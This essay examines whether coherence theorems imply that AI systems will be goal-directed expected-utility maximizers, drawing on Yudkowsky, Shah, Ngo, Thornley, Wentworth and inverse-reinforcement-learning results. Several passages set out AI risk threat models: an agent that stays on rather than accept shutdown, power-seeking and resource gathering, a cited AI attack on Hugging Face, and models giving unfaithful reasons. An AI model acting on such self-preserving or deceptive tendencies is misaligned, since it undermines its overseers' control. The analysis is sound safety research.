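Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about trades in general. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she got and received fewer for each one she gave up, so her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate. Calling this a mistake only requires assuming that Alice would like more apples. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that demonstrations like this are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and aren't proofs of one.

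Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains why AI systems would stop making mistakes such as acting on circular preferences. An agent with circular preferences between three cities might spend $150 on taxis and end up where it started. Its programmers would want to fix this to avoid wasting money. A reinforcement learning algorithm would favour versions of the agent that stayed where they were. The agent itself might notice that it was $150 poorer and no better off. Nobody has to know any decision theory for the behaviour to be corrected, as long as somebody or something detects the loss and can change the agent.

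Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a powerful agent, though he doesn't expect the agent to be perfectly coherent. He reasons that the agent could easily find and remove any mistake that people could easily foresee. He allows that an incoherence might survive if it does the agent no harm, or if the agent's abilities come from enormous computing power running fixed algorithms and its builders keep it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

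Each of these pressures acts on what the agent does. A training process that rewards efficient journeys will reinforce them, whatever the agent would say about where it wants to be. Developers may also train the agent to give sensible answers about its goals, which could make those answers consistent with one another. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the answers will match the journeys the agent takes.

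John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks that people who argue about coherence often have the wrong theorem in mind. He puts less weight on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as known, than on results such as Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, which derive them. In his summary, these results show that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some set of probabilities or wastes resources it could have kept. An observer can then infer that the system prefers X to Y if it will use up resources, which needn't be money, to get from Y to X. Wentworth expects such theorems to yield substantive predictions about a bacterium that has to use energy efficiently while swimming in search of food, though he accepts that the predictions might be wrong.

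He also points out that an idealized financial market wastes nothing and nobody can exploit it, yet in general it doesn't act like any single expected-utility maximizer. The theorems miss this possibility because they assume that a system has no internal state that affects its choices. In a market, how wealth is divided among the traders can affect what the market as a whole chooses. If the purchasing department ran as an internal market, it might pass every test for waste without having a utility function of its own.

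In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the theorems people usually cite, including Savage's and the complete class theorem, shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or be liable to follow a strategy that is worse than some available alternative. Afriat's theorem comes close to the kind of result he says is missing. It implies that if no increasing utility function explains a set of purchases, the buyer could have had the same baskets for less money. But the theorem covers only riskless purchases at known prices by a buyer who wants more of everything, and the utility function it yields contains no probabilities. It is good evidence that incoherent behaviour can be wasteful, but much weaker evidence that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid waste.

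In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a name to the goal that an observer would attribute to an AI system on this approach, the system's *behavioral objective*. They defined it as the objective that the system appears to be optimizing, or more precisely, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what an agent does, much as Afriat's method constructs a utility function from purchases. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioral objective from any objective that the system uses internally to choose its actions.

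An observer needs to see an agent in varied situations because the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. In training, for example, the behaviour of Langosco's maze agent fitted two different goals equally well. Real records often fit many reward functions, so the word "perfect" in the definition makes the task sound easier than it is.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Students of organizations express this view in the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does." Stafford Beer, a management consultant and leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organizations), held this view and thought it pointless to attribute to a system a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. Some people use the maxim as a working assumption about design. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the idea that a system's outputs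 are exactly what somebody designed it to produce.

Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. In reality, the hospital is trying to cure as many people as it can, but cancer is hard to treat, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect of moving people around. He also complained that people mostly use the maxim to make accusations, by picking the worst thing a system does and concluding that somebody wanted it.

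Many readers defended the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was a weaker claim: if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but thought the maxim expressed it badly, because systems also fail when the problem is hard or when factions have conflicting aims. One reader said the maxim is useful to a consultant who hears all day about systems that don't work, and whose managers resist changing them by repeating what the systems are supposed to be for.

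Another reader argued that Beer meant people to treat a system as a black box, since an outsider can't tell which of its effects anyone intended. Alexander replied that outsiders often can. When President Biden banned Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China, judging by the ban alone, he could have wanted to slow down Chinese AI or to save the Chinese from buying inferior chips. People could dismiss the second explanation because they knew what Biden had said, who had lobbied him and what policymakers were worried about. This is a fair objection to ignoring stated goals altogether, because they are evidence of how a system will behave, even if coherence arguments are about the behaviour itself.

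Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of a system's effects, which are to judge the system and to attribute goals to it. You can judge a system by its effects without attributing any goal to it, so you don't need a coherence argument to do so. A city that wants to cut its emissions has to count the carbon dioxide from its buses, whatever the buses are for. If an AI system leaks medical records, its operators should stop it before they find out whether the leak served some goal or came from a bug.

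Inferring a goal is useful for predicting what a system will do when its circumstances change. Alexander proposes a way to test such predictions for the hospital. If you suggested a cheap and easy way to raise the cure rate, the administrators would eventually adopt it. If the rate was about to rise to 70% and you suggested holding it at 66% by driving a recovering alcoholic doctor back to drink, they would fire you. You could predict both reactions from the goal "cure as many patients as possible with the money available", but neither from "cure two-thirds of patients". The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a related test, which is to ask whether the system would give up the bad effect if it could have the good one without it.

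Both tests depend on what the system would do if offered a different option, not on the hospital's mission statement. Alexander's criticism therefore leaves the case for behaviour largely intact, as long as behaviour includes responses to situations that haven't arisen. The criticism does rule out inferring a goal directly from an outcome. Revealed preference avoids that mistake because it always compares what the buyer chose with what else the buyer could afford. The department's March basket reveals a preference only because a cheaper basket was available. Similarly, a cure rate of two-thirds would be evidence that the hospital wanted to cure two-thirds of its patients only if it could have cured more at no extra cost. An order from Corvo in June is no evidence of how the department ranks Brisk unless Brisk had parts to sell.

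Such tests are harder to apply to composite systems. In reply to Sargeant, Alexander imagines a charity that helps the poor and pays its chief executive a high salary. The board, staff and donors would accept a way to help just as many people without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would refuse it. Alexander asks what the charity's purpose is if its actions are a compromise between these people. On the behavioural view, the answer depends on how the charity would respond to this and similar offers, and there may be no single goal that fits all its responses.

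The observer also has to decide where the system ends. Alexander's example is homelessness in San Francisco, where some groups try to build shelters while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, which helps to prolong homelessness. But treating all the groups as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness would make it harder to predict what any of them will do next. An observer of the purchasing department faces the same choice. The department's orders form a circle, from which the observer can predict that a broker will make money from it. The price agent's votes follow a consistent ranking, which the observer can use to predict how that agent will vote on the broker's next offer.

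## The objection that any behaviour maximizes something

After twenty rounds with the broker, the purchasing department has lost $30,000 and holds the contract it started with. This looks incoherent, but someone could argue that the department got exactly what it wanted. Perhaps it preferred trading in a circle twenty times to every other way the year could have gone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour can be defended this way. If the defence always succeeds, we learn nothing about a system by calling its behaviour coherent.

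### A utility function for any conduct

The defence works by assigning utilities to complete histories, which are full records of what an agent observes and does. In a world without chance, you can assign a utility of 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other. The agent has then achieved the highest possible utility.

To cover a world with chance in it, you start from the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does after any sequence of observations. For a history $h$, let

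$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows its policy gets a utility of 1 however events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so no other policy can do better. The argument holds for every policy and for any probabilities.

(Shah's own version awards a point for each prescribed action. A co-author of an earlier paper containing the same construction noted that the points have to stop for good after the first departure. Otherwise an agent might break its rule once in order to survive longer and collect more of them.)

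Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. It maximizes a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. If it breaks down at noon, the function that fits its behaviour gives a utility of 1 to breaking down at noon. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would be different because, like Omohundro's chess robot, it would have a reason to keep itself running.

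The arguments that link utility maximization to danger are about robots of the second sort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, prove that an agent will use up resources in a region it doesn't care about, but they assume that extra resources let the agent reach a strictly higher utility. That isn't true of the robot that just twitches. Shah therefore thinks that arguments for AI risk should start from goal-directedness, meaning that a system reliably acts to bring about certain future outcomes across varied circumstances. He expects people to build goal-directed systems, but for human and economic reasons that don't follow from any coherence theorem.

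He also gives a quick argument that the theorem alone can't show that advanced AI is dangerous. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could foresee everything. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern gambles, so they would be irrelevant in that world. Little more than transitivity would remain, and it would be strange if that were enough to imply a catastrophe.

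### The traveller who pays to go in a circle

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) uses Arbital's example of a circular taxi trip to show that whether behaviour is coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. The traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco.

Suppose that outcomes are world-states, meaning conditions of the world at one moment. An agent is then coherent if we can give every state a fixed value such that the agent always does what leads to the highest expected total from then on. Say the traveller makes ten circuits of the three cities in a month, spending one day in each city. Whatever values we give the cities, the circuits give the traveller the average of those values per day. Staying in the city with the highest value would give at least as much and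 save most of the $1,500 in fares. So if money is worth anything to the traveller, no values for the cities make the circuits its best plan, and its behaviour is incoherent.

Now suppose that each outcome is a world-trajectory, the whole course of the world from beginning to end. The traveller may then assign more utility to trajectories in which it travels in a circle. On this definition, no series of choices could be incoherent, for the reason Shah gave.

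No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about world-states, although insisting on them is the obvious response to the objection. Ngo thinks that people often don't care about them. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't show whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be forged. People who keep promises or refuse to lie also care about how things came about. Ordinary office rules can depend on history too. If a purchasing department's charter said that no supplier may win three contracts in a row, the department might choose Brisk over Ardle in March and Ardle over Brisk in April, at the same prices and for the same parts, which would look contradictory to an observer who considered only states.

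Restricting preferences to world-states also rules out less than it seems to, because nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller gets back to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of two other cities. If we leave memories out of the description, an agent that visits a worse place to learn something and then comes back counts as incoherent, even though the information may have been worth the fare. If we include them, the traveller has paid $150 to move between two different states, not to go in a circle.

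We usually ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, people will think you are being inconsistent, even though by then you remember having refused. Ngo accepts that this is sensible, but no axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about the memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. To get a substantive claim, we have to sort outcomes by the features that people find important. He concludes that it would be better to give up on formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. (He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad conclusion.)

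The choice between states and trajectories also affects how worrying a typical utility maximizer is. Suppose a robot can accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which gives it a choice of three others. If we assign values to the four final states at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four. Alex Turner has proved more generally that far-sighted agents with randomly chosen rewards tend to keep more final states within reach. But if we assign random values to whole histories instead, and each action leaves equally many histories open, the two actions are equally likely to be best.

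### Asking the agent what it counts as the same

Philosophers had found this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, and between mountaineering and home he picks mountaineering. These choices go in a circle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. Once we count these as two different ways of staying at home, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

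1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but anybody with circular preferences could give one like it, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out. Broome thinks we need a standard of reasonable preference to prevent this. We might count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent when the distinction gives them no good reason to care. Both remedies add a judgement about what is worth wanting, which consistency alone can't provide. They would be hard to apply to an AI system whose wants were unlike ours.

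In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) accepts that choices alone can't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. A person who picks X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X has made three choices at three different times, and the Y in the first choice may not be the same option as the Y in the second. Dreier suggests leaving the judgement to Maurice, by asking whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how the two options are related. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, then they are irrational.

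The ranking above implies that Maurice prefers staying home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. But he can never make that choice, because whenever mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. Dreier calls such preferences impractical because no possible behaviour could reveal them, and we can learn of this one only by asking Maurice.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the question can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She therefore treats going to Rome as two different options, depending on whether she could have stayed at home, and she always prefers skiing to staying at home. She fails the test that Maurice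 passes, though her choices make just as much sense. The test could be fixed by asking about every option in relation to every other, but Mamou thinks this requires too many comparisons that the agent will never face. He wants a separate theory of how agents represent their options, because standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about.

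He is right that a fixed questionnaire is not enough. But Mauricette could have answered a more open question, such as what matters to her about the options, and her answer would have led to a description under which her choices are consistent.

This makes what an agent says relevant to a test that is otherwise about behaviour. Suppose that before leaving San Francisco the traveller says it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has. The circuit then shows that it is incoherent. If it says instead that it enjoys the drive, the circuit doesn't show this, because the $150 paid for a day of driving. We are judging the same rides in both cases, but the statement determines which rides count as returning to the same place.

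In a composite system, you also have to decide whose description of the outcomes to use. The price agent in the purchasing department would say that a contract with Ardle is worth the same whether or not the department has just come back to it after a series of swaps, and the delivery and defects agents would presumably agree. By that description, the department has lost $30,000 and gained nothing. The charter doesn't help much, because the managers wrote it and the agents don't consult it.

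### If the answer is unreliable

People invent reasons for what they have already done, and Turpin and colleagues found that language models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. A traveller who claims to enjoy the drive only after someone points out the missing $150 may be making excuses. It helps to ask an agent what it wants before it knows which answer would make it look consistent.

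You can also check the answer against other choices. If Maurice is worried about looking like a coward, he should be happier to turn down a mountaineering trip that nobody else knows about. If the department is paying for the pleasure of swapping contracts, it should be willing to swap in either direction. But it would refuse to pay to exchange Ardle for Brisk, because only the delivery agent prefers Brisk, and that refusal is good evidence against a taste for swapping.

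A defender could reply that the department enjoys swapping only in the direction that loses money. No further experiment can rule that out, since the defender can keep adding exceptions. But each exception makes the supposed preference more like a list of what the department has done, which gives no basis for predicting what it will do next.

If an agent's answers fail these checks, or it won't give any, the observer has to supply the description instead and can no longer claim that the agent is failing by its own standards, because nobody has established what those are. The observer can still predict that the department will go on losing money to brokers. The unreliable answers therefore matter very little to someone who only wants to know whether a system can be exploited for money. They matter much more to someone arguing that the system will notice its losses and reform, since that argument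 depends on the system regarding them as losses.

### Having to choose and having a preference

Completeness looks like the one axiom that behaviour can't violate, because an agent that is offered two options and can't decline both will be observed to choose one. If the department has to order bearings today, it will order them from some supplier, even if it has no view on which supplier is better.

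Thornley argues that this objection confuses choosing with preferring. An agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent, or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. You can tell which by making one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots containing ten dollars each, you will prefer one of them once it has an extra dollar in it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

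Composite systems can easily have such gaps. Suppose the managers replace majority voting with a rule that the department prefers one contract to another only if all three agents do. It then has no preference between Ardle and Brisk, because the price and defects agents rank Ardle higher and the delivery agent ranks Brisk higher. If Ardle takes $100 off, all three agents prefer the discounted contract to the ordinary one, but the delivery agent still prefers Brisk to either, so the department has no preference between Brisk and the discounted contract.

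So behaviour can reveal a gap, but it takes at least three comparisons. The department always picks discounted Ardle over ordinary Ardle, and when forced to choose between Brisk and Ardle it picks arbitrarily, with or without the discount. An observer who insists that every arbitrary choice shows indifference will have to record that ordinary Ardle is as good as Brisk and that Brisk is as good as discounted Ardle. By transitivity, ordinary Ardle should then be as good as discounted Ardle, and it isn't. The observer can blame the failure on completeness or on transitivity. Either way, no utility function for the three contracts fits the choices. (With a language model there is a further possibility, that a neutral answer reflects training to avoid taking sides.)

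A broker could try to exploit the gap by offering to exchange the department's discounted Ardle contract for a Brisk contract, and then the Brisk contract for an ordinary Ardle one. The department has no preference between the two contracts in either trade, so it might accept both trades and lose $100. This is the standard money pump argument for completeness. Thornley answers that the department's preferences don't require it to accept both trades. It can follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the discounted contract, it would then refuse the ordinary Ardle contract and keep the Brisk one.

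Thornley proves that such a policy never forces an agent to take an option it likes less than another one available, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy tells it to take C, even if C is worse than B. But in that case C is also worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options. Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't know which offers are coming can blame its losses on ignorance instead of on its preferences.

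Thornley thinks this undermines more than completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete. Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a cycle, and the agent won't object. That would work on an agent that accepts every trade it doesn't dislike, but not on one that follows Thornley's policy, so the reply doesn't refute Thornley's main point.

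Shah replied with a short proof that if an agent can put a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped, it won't have circular preferences, and said that this was surely a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences isn't enough to give an agent a utility function. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about words. Shah regards the failure to establish complete preferences as part of his own objection, which is that the theorems presuppose an agent with preferences and can't show that an AI system will be one. Wentworth has argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into worse strategies than they could have followed, while Sami Petersen has argued that they needn't.

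Another reply is that an agent that follows the policy still behaves roughly as though it had picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it. Once the department has switched from the discounted contract to Brisk, it acts as if it ranked Brisk above ordinary Ardle. Without that history, it might have taken either. An observer who saw only the later choices could mistake the department for an ordinary utility maximizer. To tell the difference, the observer would have to start the department afresh several times and see whether it settled on the same ranking each time.

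### Short descriptions and fixed yardsticks

Shah's construction works for any behaviour, but it usually describes that behaviour very poorly. In a reply to Shah, Fernandez therefore proposes that we call a system goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to ask which move would help it to win, even if you could in principle work through its code by hand. To predict the twitching robot, you could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action that best satisfies Shah's utility function would be far longer and no more accurate.

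Suppose the purchasing department places a thousand orders, each a choice between two of its three suppliers. A utility function that singles out the history that occurred has to specify every choice, which takes a thousand bits. If the department follows a fixed ranking of the suppliers, there are only six possible rankings, so fewer than three bits are enough to identify the one it uses. Circular choices can also have a short description, because it takes only three bits to record which supplier wins each of the department's three pairwise votes. That is much shorter than a utility function over histories, so on Fernandez's proposal we should predict the department's orders from its votes and not treat it as a utility maximizer.

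Shah objects that the best description available depends on how much the observer knows. Many people can best predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Fernandez answers that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that what matters is how powerful an optimizer the system is under the best description. Fernandez's other version of the proposal, which compares the lengths of programs, depends less on the observer. But you have to know a good deal about a system's behaviour before you can tell which description is shortest. So the proposal is a good account of what it means to attribute a goal, but it gives no reason to expect that future AI systems will have one.

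Looking at what a system would do in other circumstances can also help, as in the tests of the cancer hospital. A program might pick A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A, even if somebody wipes its memory before each choice. The program hasn't changed between choices, so Ngo's point about memories doesn't apply, and no ranking of the three letters fits. But someone could still say the program maximizes something by treating "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes, as Maurice did with staying at home. Counterfactual behaviour rules out explanations that fit only what actually happened, but not Shah's construction from a policy, which covers every situation the agent could face.

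Wentworth answers the objection by fixing the standard before looking at the system. He grants that any system does as well as possible by some standard invented to suit it, but not every system does as well as possible with money, energy, or some distant part of the world that people care about for their own reasons. He thinks coherence theorems get their content from these standards, when they have any. He also thinks coherence has little meaning for an agent that cares only about the immediate effects of its actions, and becomes substantive when the agent is working towards something far off.

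Even with a fixed yardstick, avoiding waste isn't quite the same as maximizing expected utility. A commenter showed this with a bet on a coin. You pay a dollar to call heads or tails, and if you are right you get three dollars back. You can also pass:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | +$2 | −$1 |
| Call tails | −$1 | +$2 |
| Pass | $0 | $0 |

Each call does worse than passing if it is wrong, so neither beats passing outright. But no expected-money maximizer would pass. If the agent gives heads probability $p$, calling heads is worth $3p - 1$ dollars on average and calling tails is worth $2 - 3p$. These add up to one dollar, so at least one is worth 50 cents or more. To show that passing is wasteful, we have to let the agent choose its call at random. If it tosses its own coin to decide, it gains 50 cents on average however the other coin lands. Wentworth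 acknowledges that a proof along these lines needs extra steps.

### Training on outcomes

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied that Shah had not followed the original argument. He started from Arbital's point that training which scores a system on outcomes removes strategies of paying to trade in circles, much as natural selection does in animals. One can imagine an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference along with the trades. He cited the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of the competent behaviour that results.

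Other commenters replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds the premise Shah said was missing. The case for danger has two parts: an AI system will care about outcomes, and a very capable system that does so will protect itself and gather resources. Coherence arguments help with the second part. A claim about how companies will train their systems can support the first, but people can dispute it as a prediction about companies and training.

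One commenter illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a high-school class. The pupils want the prices on the screen to match their favourite silly numbers and don't care how much play money they finish with. Easy profits will be everywhere, and no theorem about markets guarantees that they will disappear. A commenter on the other side answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently. But that happens only if the losers can't get more money and somebody in the class wants it or trades in a way that collects it. Competition produces coherence with respect to whatever the competitors need to keep competing.

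The dispute is partly about what counts as a coherence argument. If the term covers only arguments that an agent does worse by its own standards, Yudkowsky's point about training is a separate premise, because the training score measures success by the trainer's standards. The premise is still strong, since companies do train systems on whether a task succeeds.

It is less certain how far this applies. Training can act on a strange preference only if the preference affects the score, so one that never comes up in training, or doesn't lower the score there, could survive. Trainers can also score the actions themselves. In a method called MONA, the agent is rewarded for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's opinion of the step, but not for later results, so it has less reason to set up a trick over several steps. A company might likewise train a trading system to act as a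 profit-maximizing system would, except when that would be illegal. Such a system would have preferences about its own conduct as well as about profits, and those preferences needn't be incoherent.

(Katja Grace's reply to Shah appeals to preferences that lie behind an agent's behaviour, so it belongs with the case for inner preferences.)

### Where the restrictions come from

A coherence argument about behaviour can rule out some behaviour only if something limits the outcomes that an agent's utility function can distinguish. In Afriat's test, the limit comes from the economist's assumptions about which goods are the same and whether buyers want more of them. For Maurice, it comes from his own account of what he cares about, and in Yudkowsky's argument, it comes from the score used in training. In each case a person or a process that people set up, rather than the axioms, determines what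 counts as ending up in the same situation with less.

Forecasters should therefore say which limit applies and why it will hold for the system in question. Suppose the managers replace the purchasing department with a single AI system and train it on the total cost of each quarter's orders. They have good reason to expect that it won't pay a broker $1,500 to get its own contract back, at least if training includes brokers or something like them. If they also train it never to buy from a supplier under investigation for fraud, it may pay more for the same bearings in April than it did in March. An observer who knows only the prices will think the system is wasting money, even though it is doing what the managers trained it to do.

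## How far behaviour identifies a single goal

An observer who looked beyond prices might notice that the AI system never buys from suppliers under investigation for fraud. But its orders might also fit a goal of avoiding suppliers in the news, or of avoiding ones that might embarrass its managers. Even when some choices would have counted as incoherent, the choices a system actually makes can fit several goals, and those goals may lead to different choices later.

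Suppose a firm scores its plans for profit and for safety, where higher scores are better. It chooses a plan with profit 10 and safety 2, written (10, 2), over a plan with scores (6, 8). Later it chooses (9, 4) over (12, 1).

An economist might assume that the firm maximizes a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on profit and $1-w$ on safety. The first choice then requires

$$10w + 2(1-w) \;\geq\; 6w + 8(1-w),$$

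which means that $w$ is at least 0.6. By the same method, the second choice requires $w$ to be at most 0.5. No weight fits both choices, so the economist concludes that the firm is incoherent.

But other goals fit. If the firm wants as much profit as it can get with a safety score of at least 2, both choices are correct, because (10, 2) earns more than (6, 8) and (12, 1) falls below the limit. Both are also correct if the firm values each doubling of the safety score above 1 at 1.75 units of profit. (10, 2) is then worth 11.75 against 11.25 for (6, 8), and (9, 4) is worth 12.5 against 12 for (12, 1). Or the firm may put safety first and have chosen (10, 2) by mistake.

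So whether an observer judges the behaviour incoherent depends on which goals they consider and how many errors they allow. Here the apparent incoherence more likely comes from the economist's formula than from the firm, since the formula assigns the same value to an extra point of safety whether the plan is dangerous or already very safe.

The surviving goals aren't interchangeable. Two more choices would tell them apart, as long as the firm made no further mistakes:

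| Goal | (20, 1) or (5, 2) | (10, 2) or (9, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Most profit with safety of at least 2 | (5, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Each doubling of safety worth 1.75 | (20, 1) | (9, 16) |
| Safety first | (5, 2) | (9, 16) |

### What experiments can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. Like a constant utility function, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000. Economists can assume that buyers want more goods, but there may be no equally obvious assumption about an unfamiliar AI system.

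Joar Skalse and co-authors have classified the changes to a reward function that leave an agent's behaviour the same. Some of these are harmless. Suppose we give the agent a bonus $\Phi$ for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ to move from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. Along any route the added terms cancel, except for the one for the starting state, which the agent can't change. If the task ends, the bonus for the final state must be zero. The agent therefore ranks its plans exactly as before, and would do so in any other environment.

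Other changes to a reward can affect behaviour once circumstances change. Suppose half of a department's rush orders arrive on Monday and half on Friday. One buyer gets a reward of 10 for a Monday delivery and nothing for a Friday one, while another gets 5 for either day. A rush order is worth 5 on average to both buyers, so they will place the same orders. If the courier improves and nine in ten orders arrive on Monday, a rush order is worth 9 to the first buyer and still 5 to the second, and they may start to behave differently.

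An experimenter can create such changes on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did with the line and the gem in their maze. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that experiments of this kind can, in principle, identify an agent's reward function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary in any utility function. This is possible if the experimenter can watch the agent act optimally in a wide enough range of environments.

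That result assumes that the agent maximizes utility perfectly, sees its whole environment, and carries its goal into every new environment without error. It also assumes that the experimenter can freely design those environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and think they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

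### Goals and mistakes

Without the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, experiments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate an agent's reward function $R$ from its planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. A pair explains a pattern of behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three explanations are always available:

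- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each thing it does and 0 for anything else, and a *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for each thing it does and 0 for anything else, and an *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The agent's reward is always zero, and an *indifferent* planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

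The observer can't choose between these three explanations by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all three still fit that behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to decide between the three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies the planner and the reward, much as Fernandez compares program lengths to decide whether a system is goal-directed. Each of the three explanations needs only a few lines more than a program for the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because running the explanation has to produce the behaviour.

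An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers can change how much people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's goals would have to separate such effects from their real tastes.

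Even if we found the reasonable explanation, we could put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The new explanation would be about as short and predict the same behaviour, but it would attribute the opposite goal to the agent. So we can't tell from simplicity whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

These results depend on a programming language that can express a few basic steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer, and they support this with examples instead of a proof. But the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

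They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he does have them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but either could explain the call.

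If Alice knows Bob's cards and folds whenever she is ahead, we will conclude that she wants him to win. But this assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows, which rules out an anti-greedy Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting rationally. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

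For a trained AI system, the training usually provides some evidence for this assumption apart from the behaviour itself. If developers have spent months training a system to complete tasks, it would be bizarre to claim that its goal is to fail at them and that it only ever succeeds by mistake. This evidence makes the most extreme alternatives implausible, but it doesn't settle which of several sensible goals the system has, or which of its stranger actions are errors.

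### Agents with the same goal and different beliefs

Even if we knew an agent's goal, we might not be able to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for agents that maximize expected utility exactly. The paper assumes that an observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

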